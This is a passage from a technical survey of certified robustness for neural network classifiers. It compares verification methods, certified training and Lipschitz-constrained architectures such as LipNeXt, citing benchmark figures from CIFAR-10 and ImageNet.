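for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The verifier substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has bounds in terms of the original input, and dependencies can cancel along the way. In the toy network, $h_1 \le (x_1 + x_2 + 2)/2$ and $h_2 \le (x_1 - x_2 + 2)/2$. The $x_2$ terms cancel in the sum, so $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$, and the margin is at least −0.5. This is better than −1.5 but still not a certificate.

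A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, a slope of 0 gives the range $[-1, 1]$, the same as interval arithmetic gives, while a slope of ½ gives $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

Semidefinite relaxation goes further by also tracking products of pairs of neurons. It starts from an exact description of $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$:

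$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h\,(h - z) = 0.$$

If $v$ is a vector containing 1 and all the network's values, then every product in these conditions is an entry of the matrix $P = vv^\top$. Requiring $P$ to have exactly this form would be as hard as the original problem. The relaxation requires only that $P$ is positive semidefinite, which means that $w^\top P w \ge 0$ for every vector $w$. On the toy network this gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$, so the margin is at least about 0.09 and the input is certified. However, $P$ has an entry for every pair of values, and solvers slow down quickly as it grows.

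### Branch and bound

Intervals, linear relaxation and semidefinite relaxation are incomplete methods. A positive bound is a proof, but a negative one could mean either that an adversarial example exists or that the bound is loose. A complete method always settles the question if it has enough time. The leading complete method is branch and bound, which Li, Xie and Li, in *SoK Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, call the most scalable kind of verification so far. It works like this:

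1. Compute a linear bound on the margin. If it is positive, stop.
2. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and split the problem into two cases, one where its sum is positive and one where it is negative. The neuron is linear in each case.
3. Bound each case separately, and keep splitting the ones without a proof.
4. Stop when every case has a proof, when the search finds an adversarial example, or when time runs out.

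On the toy network, the verifier can split on $x_1 + x_2$. If this sum is negative, $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 \le 2$, so the margin is at least 0.5. If it is positive, the linear bound is still −0.5, so the verifier has to split again on $x_1 - x_2$. Both new cases have a margin of at least 0.5. The proof takes three cases instead of all four, and on larger networks this pruning can save nearly all the work.

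| Method | Lower bound on the toy network's margin | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | no |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 | no |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.09 | no |
| Branch and bound | 0.5 (the true minimum) | yes |

The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. It computes linear bounds for many cases at once on a graphics card, and its β part incorporates the conditions from each split into the bounds. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states. For smaller networks, it can use a mixed-integer solver, which is another complete method.

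### What verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on hardware of equal cost. In 2025 it had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 report ranks 13 tools on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total, and α,β-CROWN came first. The benchmarks vary enormously in size:

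| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Image generators with a discriminator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes |

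The 18 problems in the last row range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel, so their place in the competition doesn't show that anyone can verify an ImageNet classifier against ordinary ℓ∞ attacks. The transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers deliberately made them narrow. They classify about 60% of clean images correctly, and the perturbation limit is only 1/255.

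A network's inclusion in a benchmark is weak evidence of how many of its inputs a verifier can settle, partly because benchmark designers often remove the easy ones. For a new benchmark in 2026 that reports results on whole test sets, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks to be easy to certify, four on CIFAR-10 and two on Tiny ImageNet. He gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems, and it settled 95% of them. It timed out most often on a wide seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, where it left 14.3% of the problems undecided. Although the method is complete, the time limit meant that it could certify an accuracy of only 60.3% for that network, whose true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%.

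Incomplete methods still do fairly well. SuperSimple, a baseline entry that tries PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, finished ninth, ahead of four other tools.

The competition also tests whether verifiers are correct. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The 3-SAT networks help test correctness because their designer knows the right answers in advance, and SoundnessBench contains hidden adversarial examples that PGD has trouble finding. Rounding still complicates the scoring. Since 2026, an adversarial example that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs still earns points, but it no longer counts as refuting another tool's proof. These checks seem worthwhile because Tobler and colleagues found bugs in a published certifier, and because people now write verifiers with AI coding assistants. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, came out of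 two months of work with Claude Code.

### Faster semidefinite certification

Semidefinite methods have had trouble with many classes, because they usually solve a separate problem for every wrong class. CIFAR-100 needs 99 of them per image. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine these into one. They add a variable $\beta_j$ for each wrong class $j$, which is 1 for the class that comes closest to winning and 0 for the others, and minimise

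$$f_y - \sum_j \beta_j f_j, \qquad \sum_j \beta_j = 1.$$

In the exact problem, this minimum equals the smallest of the separate minima, so one non-negative lower bound covers all classes. The method also removes stable neurons from the matrix, dropping those that are always inactive and replacing those that are always active with linear expressions in earlier layers. Some products between distant layers then fall outside the matrix, so the method can only bound them, which loosens the result somewhat.

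The networks below are small and fully connected, and the times are averages per image on a 64-core machine. The older method, by Batten and colleagues, splits the matrix by layer but solves each class separately.

| Network and ℓ∞ limit | New method: certified | New method: time | Older method: certified | Older method: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100, 0.026 | 25 of 96 | 98 minutes | 41 of 96 | 9 minutes |
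| MNIST, 9 layers of 200, 0.015 | 71 of 100 | 84 minutes | 56 of 100 | 15 minutes |
| CIFAR-100, 0.001 | 121 of 139 | 35 minutes | – | 20 hours (one image) |

Boyer and colleagues claim the best trade-off between time and certification. Their claim holds for CIFAR-100, where the new method is about 34 times faster, but that comparison rests on a single image. On MNIST the older method is much faster, and on the smaller network it also certifies more images. The CIFAR-100 test is also undemanding, with a perturbation limit of 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level. The network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly before any perturbation.

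The more convincing result comes from a dataset that merges several collections of character and clothing images. As the number of classes grew from 5 to 67, the new method's running time stayed roughly constant, while that of a method that handles one class at a time rose steeply. Still, 35 minutes per image for a small network is far from practical.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Verifiers do badly on networks that weren't trained for verification, even if they were trained adversarially. Mao and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 2/255. It kept 72.4% accuracy under attack, but a complete verifier certified none of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Ten images are a small sample (a certified accuracy of 20% would give the same result about one time in ten), but the result was the same on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet.

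Certified training trains the network to be easier for the verifier to certify. The basic version computes interval bounds for each training image and trains on the loss at the worst margin those bounds allow. Lowering this loss requires weights that keep the intervals narrow.

In most experiments, tighter bounds make this training less effective, even though it then guards against fewer impossible attacks. The usual explanation is that tighter relaxations produce a loss that is harder to minimise. For example, a common rule in linear relaxation sets the lower slope to 1 if $u > -l$ and to 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump, whereas interval bounds change continuously. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, also point to evidence that training with intervals produces networks on which interval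 bounds are fairly tight, while training with the other relaxations doesn't have a similar effect. How loose interval bounds are on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to how loose they are on a network trained with them.

The pattern has exceptions, such as CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the inner layers and linear relaxation for the final output. In Mao and colleagues' tests, it had higher certified accuracy than plain IBP on Tiny ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (57.1% against 56.0%), but lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (32.6% against 35.3%).

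The more successful methods since then keep the intervals but use less of them, because intervals over the whole ball restrict the network too much:

- **SABR** runs PGD to find a near-worst input, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around that input.
- **TAPS** splits the network in two, and uses intervals for the first part and PGD for the second. Intervals overestimate the worst loss and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.
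- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the two losses, $(1-\tau)L_{\mathrm{PGD}} + \tau L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$.

These losses are no longer upper bounds, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a complete verifier produces them after training.

Two papers from 2026 add a teacher, a network with the same architecture that has already had adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains the student to bring its features (the values entering the last layer) closer to the teacher's. It does this for attacked images and for the interval bounds on the features. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, instead trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image, and adds the ordinary interval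 loss.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

All the networks below have the same general seven-layer design, which reaches a clean accuracy of 91.3% without any robustness training. The last row shows the better of Kaulen's two networks at each limit.

| Training | 2/255: clean | 2/255: certified | 8/255: clean | 8/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7% | about 0% | 78.7% | about 0% |
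| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark network | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |

At 2/255, the benchmark network certifies ten percentage points more images than IBP, and its clean accuracy is 16 points higher. Compared with the adversarially trained network, its clean accuracy is about five points lower, and its certified accuracy of 66.0% is about six points below that network's 72.4% accuracy under attack.

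At 8/255, the newer methods together have added only about half a point to IBP's certified accuracy, but up to nine points to its clean accuracy. The certified figures are close to the 35.9% accuracy that the PGD-trained network keeps under attack. However, EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training in the same study, kept 42.5%, and both adversarially trained networks have clean accuracy more than 20 points higher than the networks trained for certification. The best certified result at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison is SortNet's 40.4%, which comes from a built-in Lipschitz bound.

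Small differences in this table mean little. Mao and colleagues found that researchers had tuned older methods badly, used different verifiers, and in some cases mishandled batch normalisation (a step that rescales values inside the network). After Mao's team fixed these problems for every method, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy fell from 10.4 points to 8.4 at 2/255, and from 0.5 points to 0.1 at 8/255.

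The gap between the two methods that use a teacher depends on the training set-up. In the published figures, AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by half a point of certified accuracy at 2/255. When Melis and colleagues trained both in the same code with the same teacher, the lead grew to 5.4 points because CC-Dist's certified accuracy fell to 59.8%. However, they used the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy in both comparisons.

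Users can partly control this trade-off. When Melis and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the interval loss on Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the interval loss had too little influence to keep the network verifiable.

### Classes, inputs and neurons

"Verification doesn't scale" can refer to the number of classes, the number of inputs or the size of the network, and progress on one may not help with the others.

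The number of classes is the easiest aspect of size to handle. An ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes needs 999 comparisons per image, but interval bounds can cover all of them in a single pass. The original CROWN-IBP required too much computation for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet until Xu and colleagues found a way to bound the final loss directly, which removed the extra computation for each class. Boyer and colleagues have done something similar for semidefinite bounds. More classes still make certificates rarer because the correct class must outscore more alternatives, and a faster algorithm won't change that.

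Having more inputs makes verification harder in two ways. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel, so a neuron connected to the whole image has an interval whose width grows with the number of pixels. A standard ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. With few inputs, the verifier can also branch by splitting the range of each input instead of splitting neurons. Halving each range gives 32 smaller boxes for five inputs, but $2^{3072}$ for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. This is why the competition can include image generators with up to 68 million parameters, which have only five inputs. Smoothing doesn't need to split anything, but high-dimensional inputs also cause problems for it under norms other than ℓ2.

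The effect of network size is the hardest to specify, because the difficulty of verification depends on the number of unstable neurons. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, verification timed out more than twice as often on Kaulen's wide CIFAR-10 network as on the standard one. At 8/255, it timed out on about 1.3% of problems for each network, probably because training for a larger limit relies more on the interval loss and leaves fewer neurons unstable. Verification is therefore easier on the networks that have lost more accuracy. Researchers have certified much larger networks, including some on ImageNet, by building a Lipschitz bound into the layers so that there are no cases to search.

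## Networks built with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A small upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant $L$ lets us certify a prediction with one forward pass and one division. Ordinary training doesn't produce networks with a useful bound, so researchers constrain the layers to obtain one.

### The margin certificate

Suppose a classifier gives an input the scores 3, 2 and −1, so its margin is 1. To change the prediction, an attacker has to close the gap between the top two scores. The smallest change that does this lowers the first by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, which moves the vector of scores by $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.707$. If the network is 1-Lipschitz ($L = 1$, with the ℓ2 norm for both inputs and scores), moving the scores that far requires a perturbation of ℓ2 size at least 0.707, so 0.707 is a certified radius.

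The same argument gives the ℓ2 case of the general formula from the first section. For the predicted class $y$ and any other class $k$,

$$f_y(x+\delta) - f_k(x+\delta) \;\ge\; m(x) - \sqrt{2}\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \;\ge\; m(x) - \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is the length of the vector with 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, which picks out the difference between the two scores. The right-hand side stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below

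$$r = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The calculation uses no random numbers, so there is no failure probability $\alpha$, although Tobler and colleagues showed that an implementation can still be wrong. Computing $L$ may take a while, but it is needed only once per network.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set this way in 0.4 seconds. Randomised smoothing took 36,845.5 seconds, just over ten hours, with the same network design. That is about 92,000 times as long, which is roughly the number of noisy copies that smoothing usually classifies for each image.

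### Why the bound is useless for ordinary networks

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to get. If one layer can stretch distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together can stretch them by at most 6. For a whole network with layers $h_1, \dots, h_n$,

$$L \;\le\; \mathrm{Lip}(h_1)\,\mathrm{Lip}(h_2)\cdots\mathrm{Lip}(h_n).$$

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a tight bound only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, together they leave every input unchanged. The true constant is then 1, but the product of the two layers' constants is 4. With ten such pairs, the product is more than a million, while the true constant is still 1.

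Leino and colleagues found an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of around $10^7$ for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. With a margin of 10, the certified radius would be 0.0000007.

### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix $W$ satisfies $W^\top W = I$. It rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, because

$$\|Wx\|_2^2 = x^\top W^\top W x = \|x\|_2^2.$$

Such a layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and stretches no direction more than any other, so mismatched directions are no longer a problem. The product of the layers' constants is 1 at any depth.

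The ReLU activation function is 1-Lipschitz, but it sets negative values to zero and so loses some of the differences between inputs. Lipschitz networks mostly use MinMax instead, which sorts each pair of values, larger first. Because MinMax only reorders values, it doesn't change the length of gradients during backpropagation.

An ordinary training step would ruin the orthogonality. The usual solution is to train an unconstrained set of numbers and convert them into an orthogonal matrix each time the network runs. The Cayley transform, for example, takes a matrix $V$ with $V^\top = -V$ and computes

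$$W = (I+V)^{-1}(I-V).$$

In two dimensions this gives every rotation except a half turn. Luo and colleagues point out that in any dimension it can't produce an orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses any direction.

### GloRo training

GloRo, the method that Leino and colleagues introduced, leaves the layers free and penalises steepness during training. It adds an artificial class, written $\bot$, which means "not certified". If the network predicts class $j$, the new class gets the score

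$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\big(f_i(x) + \epsilon K_{ji}\big),$$

where $K_{ji}$ bounds how fast the gap between classes $j$ and $i$ can change. This is the best score any rival could reach, relative to $f_j$, within distance $\epsilon$. Suppose the top scores are 3 and 2 and $K_{ji} = 1.4$. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, the artificial class scores 2.7 and the prediction has a certificate. For $\epsilon = 1$ it scores 3.4 and wins, so there is no certificate.

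The label $\bot$ is never correct, so a standard training loss penalises the network whenever $\bot$ scores highly. Training can reduce that penalty by widening the margin or by lowering the layers' Lipschitz constants. On CIFAR-10 the product bound fell to 15.8. Leino and colleagues found that the true constant was at least 11.0, so the bound was at most 44% too high.

Leino and colleagues prove that a single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space can be enough to certify every robust input, even though it also covers regions where no real image lies. Inputs with different labels that are all robust at radius $\epsilon$ must be more than $2\epsilon$ apart. A function that returns the distance to the boundary halfway between differently labelled inputs has a Lipschitz constant of 1 everywhere and certifies them all. They acknowledge that training may not find such a function.

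In practice, a two-million-parameter GloRo network had a clean accuracy of 77.0% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 58.4% at radius 36/255 (about 0.141), the usual radius in this line of work. The same design with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 85.7% and no certificates at that radius. The PGD attack reduced the GloRo network's accuracy to 69.2%, so about one image in nine withstood the attack but wasn't certified, and its robustness was unknown.

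### LiResNet and the first ImageNet results

A function that can't change quickly needs more parameters to fit the same data. Hu, Zou and colleagues cite a theoretical result in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) that fitting data smoothly can multiply the number of parameters needed by the input dimension. Yet adding layers had not helped earlier Lipschitz networks, and Hu, Zou and colleagues traced part of the problem to residual blocks.

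A residual block adds its input to the output of a small network $g$, so it computes $x + g(x)$. The simplest bound on its Lipschitz constant is $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(g)$, which is exact only if $g$ changes in the same direction as $x$. If $g(x) = -x/2$, the block halves its input and has a constant of 0.5, but the bound is 1.5, and such overestimates multiply from block to block.

LiResNet (linear residual network) makes $g$ a single convolution with no activation and puts the activations between blocks. Each block is then a linear map, so power iteration can estimate its Lipschitz constant directly. On CIFAR-10, going from 6 to 18 blocks raised certified accuracy from 65.5% to 66.6%. Conventional residual networks stayed at about 60%, and plain convolutional networks of that depth failed to train.

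The second change was to the loss. GloRo's loss pushes back only the closest rival class, and with many classes the closest rival keeps changing. On Tiny ImageNet, it differed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of images early in training. The EMMA loss (efficient margin maximisation) raises the score of every wrong class at once:

$$-\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x) + \tilde\epsilon_i K_{yi}}}.$$

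Here $\tilde\epsilon_i$ is the radius already certified against class $i$, clipped to between 0 and the target $\epsilon$. While the network scores class $i$ above the correct class, $\tilde\epsilon_i$ is zero and training works on accuracy alone. As the margin grows, training requires more robustness. EMMA gained 1.5 points of certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but only 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

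With both changes, LiResNet reached a clean accuracy of 45.6% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 35.0% at radius 36/255. Hu and colleagues describe this result as the first to scale fast deterministic certificates to ImageNet. They certified all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute. Park and colleagues estimate that smoothing would take more than 1,500 hours to do the same.

### Too little capacity

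These networks underfit, which is unusual in deep learning. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) report in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that even large LiResNets couldn't memorise the CIFAR-10 training set. The researchers added eight wide, fully connected orthogonal layers to the end of the network, which would normally risk overfitting, and trained on both real images and images from a diffusion model. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 rose from 70.0% to 78.1%.

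Part of that accuracy depends on the generated images. The new network (CHORD LiResNet) certified 78.1% when trained with three generated images for every real one, and 69.2% when trained on real images alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images are easier to classify on average, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on outliers.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, addressed the same shortage by changing the loss. Their loss first trains the network toward a moderate margin on every image, then gives less weight to images that already have a large one, which leaves capacity for the rest.

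They also introduced a cheaper orthogonal layer, the block reflector:

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

This reverses every direction in the span of $V$'s columns and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. If $V$ is the single column $(1, 1)$, then $W$ sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(-x_2, -x_1)$, which has the same length. $V$ can have few columns, so the matrix to invert is small. For convolutions, a Fourier transform turns the operation into one matrix multiplication per frequency, and the formula applies to each one.

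The block reflector formula needs no iterative approximation. Two leading alternatives do, and with too few steps or unfavorable weights they can produce layers that aren't 1-Lipschitz, which would invalidate the certificate. A block reflector can't represent every orthogonal matrix, but this seems to matter little. When Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in the same general architecture on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, and the block reflector scored highest.

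On ImageNet, BRONet's certified accuracy was 2.3 points higher than that of the LiResNet baseline. The new loss contributed 1.3 of those points, and the block reflector and a different pooling layer added half a point each. The block reflector's main advantages are therefore its efficiency and exactness.

### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) reported networks with one and two billion parameters. These networks leave out the conversion to orthogonal matrices and the convolutions, which were the two most computationally demanding parts of earlier designs.

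**Training.** LipNeXt stores each orthogonal matrix $X$ directly and updates it by multiplying it by a small rotation, $X \leftarrow X\exp(A)$ with $A^\top = -A$. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so no conversion is necessary. The exponential is expensive, but large networks train with small steps, and for a small $A$ the first few terms of its series are enough:

$$\exp(A) \approx I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2.$$

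In two dimensions, a rotation by 0.03 radians computed this way stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. Over a hundred thousand such steps, the stretching could add up to 1%, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data. It also averages recent updates to keep training stable.

**Architecture.** Convolutions let a network combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Apart from a possible change of sign, that is just a shift of the image. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts. Each block does the following:

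1. Add a learned value to each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions, and leave the other three quarters in place.
4. Undo the first mixing and apply a second orthogonal matrix.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also hurt, reducing it to 67.4%.

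LipNeXt's operations are all ordinary matrix multiplications, which modern processors run efficiently in 16-bit arithmetic. LiResNet occasionally overflowed at that precision, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers. On eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes with the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes with BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

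| Network | Parameters | Generated images in training? | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51–86 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| CHORD LiResNet | 83–98 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

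(The ranges are there because published parameter counts disagree.)

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves on earlier work by 3 points at this radius, but it leads the BRONet trained with generated images, which is included in their own comparison, by only half a point. Clean accuracy improves more, by 4.7 points. LipNeXt might also gain from generated images on ImageNet, as it did on CIFAR-10.

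The evidence that larger networks do better is stronger at radius 1, where LiResNet had a clean accuracy of 18.8% and a certified accuracy of 14.2%, compared with 41.0% and 22.4% for the larger LipNeXt. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at the same radius, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so certified accuracy rose by an average of just under two percentage points each time the parameters doubled. Adding layers beyond 64 did not help further.

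A larger network can also certify fewer images when training data is scarce. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certified 43.3% of images at 108/255, compared with 45.9% for the 64-million-parameter version. With generated images, a 512-million-parameter version reached a clean accuracy of 92.7% and certified 81.7% of images at 36/255.

### Are certified methods still slow and hard to scale?

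The criticism about speed no longer applied to these networks by 2021. The criticism about network size applied for longer, but it is hard to maintain now that LipNeXt has two billion parameters. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million, although this comparison somewhat favors LipNeXt because a verifier must handle networks that other people designed.

Certified accuracy has grown much less than model size. From LiResNet to LipNeXt, the parameter count grew more than twentyfold, while certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by about six points.

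Smoothing still certifies more images. Hu and colleagues compared CHORD LiResNet with published smoothing results on CIFAR-10 at the same ℓ2 radii, using a separate network for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues' smoothing | CHORD LiResNet | Best smoothing result in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.0% | 69.5% | 79.3% |
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 52.2% | 65.5% |
| 0.75 | 32.0% | 41.7% | 51.9% |
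| 1.0 | 22.0% | 35.1% | 39.8% |

The deterministic network beats the original form of smoothing at every radius but loses to the best later version by 5 to 13 percentage points. LipNeXt still trails smoothing on CIFAR-10. Its strongest network there reaches 55.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). Certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows, so the network certifies at most 55.8% at 0.5, where smoothing with a diffusion model reaches 65.5%.

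On ImageNet the gap is wider. At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 37% for plain smoothing and 67.0% for DensePure. At 36/255, LipNeXt certifies 41.2%, less than the 49% that Cohen and colleagues' classifier certified at 0.5, a radius more than three times as large.

In return, a Lipschitz network certifies an input in one pass, with no risk that an unlucky sample makes the certificate wrong. Avoiding that risk is a smaller advantage than its supporters suggest. When all the samples agree, the number that smoothing needs grows only with $\ln(1/\alpha)$ as the allowed failure rate $\alpha$ falls, not exponentially, as Hu and colleagues claim in their LiResNet paper. Speed seems the better reason to choose a Lipschitz network, especially for a system that has to certify every input it receives.

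### What the constraint still costs

The LipNeXt network for radius 36/255 misclassifies 43% of clean ImageNet images, and the one for radius 1 misclassifies 59%. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier misclassifies 33% at its lowest noise level.

The radii are also small in absolute terms. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 36/255 can change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or many values by much less. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet image by a single step gives a perturbation of ℓ2 size about 1.5. This is roughly the attack that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, and it is larger than both radii tested for LipNeXt.

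Researchers have to design and train a Lipschitz network specifically for certification, whereas they can apply smoothing to an existing model. Self-attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. While developing LiResNet, Hu and colleagues tried substitutes that do have one, but none was competitive, probably because the available bounds were loose. LipNeXt uses other ideas from transformer-era networks but not attention.

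The construction also depends on Euclidean length. Rotating the vector $(1, 1)$ by 45 degrees gives $(0, \sqrt{2})$, which has the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm 1.41 times as large. A layer that never increases distances in one norm can therefore increase them in another, and Leino and colleagues found that the product bound was loose for ℓ∞.

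## Certificates that cover only one norm

A certificate in one norm implies a certificate in every other norm, but the implied radius can be too small to be useful. How much the radius shrinks depends on the number of input values, $d$, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a standard ImageNet image.

### Converting between norms

For any perturbation and any $p < q$,

$$\|\delta\|_q \;\le\; \|\delta\|_p \;\le\; d^{\,1/p-1/q}\,\|\delta\|_q.$$

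The first inequality becomes an equality when the attacker changes a single value, and the second does when the attacker changes every value by the same amount.

A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also guarantees an ℓ1 radius of at least 0.5, because a perturbation's ℓ2 size is never larger than its ℓ1 size. But it guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $0.5/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, because a perturbation of ℓ∞ size $t$ can have an ℓ2 size of up to $t\sqrt{d}$. This ℓ∞ radius is about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33/255 on ImageNet.

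| Norm of the certificate | Implied ℓ1 radius | Implied ℓ2 radius | Implied ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, radius $r$ | $r$ | $r/\sqrt{d}$ | $r/d$ |
| ℓ2, radius $r$ | $r$ | $r$ | $r/\sqrt{d}$ |
| ℓ∞, radius $r$ | $r$ | $r$ | $r$ |

The ImageNet radius of 0.33/255 has no practical use because any change to an 8-bit image file has an ℓ∞ size of at least 1/255, so the certificate covers no altered file. The last row of the table looks better than it is because ℓ∞ radii are already small. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 implies an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, less than a quarter of the 36/255 that researchers usually test on Lipschitz networks.

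These are the largest radii that follow from the certificate alone, but the classifier's true radii may be larger. In the toy spam filter, the ℓ2 radius of 0.4 implies an ℓ1 radius of 0.4 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.283, while the true values are 0.5 and 0.286.

Converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ certificates can work well on small images. The best smoothing result in Hu and colleagues' comparison certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Those images are also certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, where the best network trained for ℓ∞ verification certified 66.0%. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and even at a radius of 1, smoothing certified only 39.8%. On ImageNet, 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, more than three times the largest radius that smoothing can certify with 100,000 noisy copies and $\sigma = 1$.

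### Why each method favours one norm

In randomised smoothing, the shape of the noise determines which norm the certificate covers. Suppose each pixel gets independent uniform noise between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, so the noisy copies fill a cube around the input. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the cube, and at most a share $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$ of the shifted cube lies outside the original. As in Levine and Feizi's deterministic method, this gives an ℓ1 radius of $2\lambda(p_A - \tfrac12)$. If the attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount, the cubes overlap very little, because the shares lying outside add up over thousands of pixels. Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 because it is spherically symmetric, so shifts of the same ℓ2 length reduce the overlap equally in every direction.

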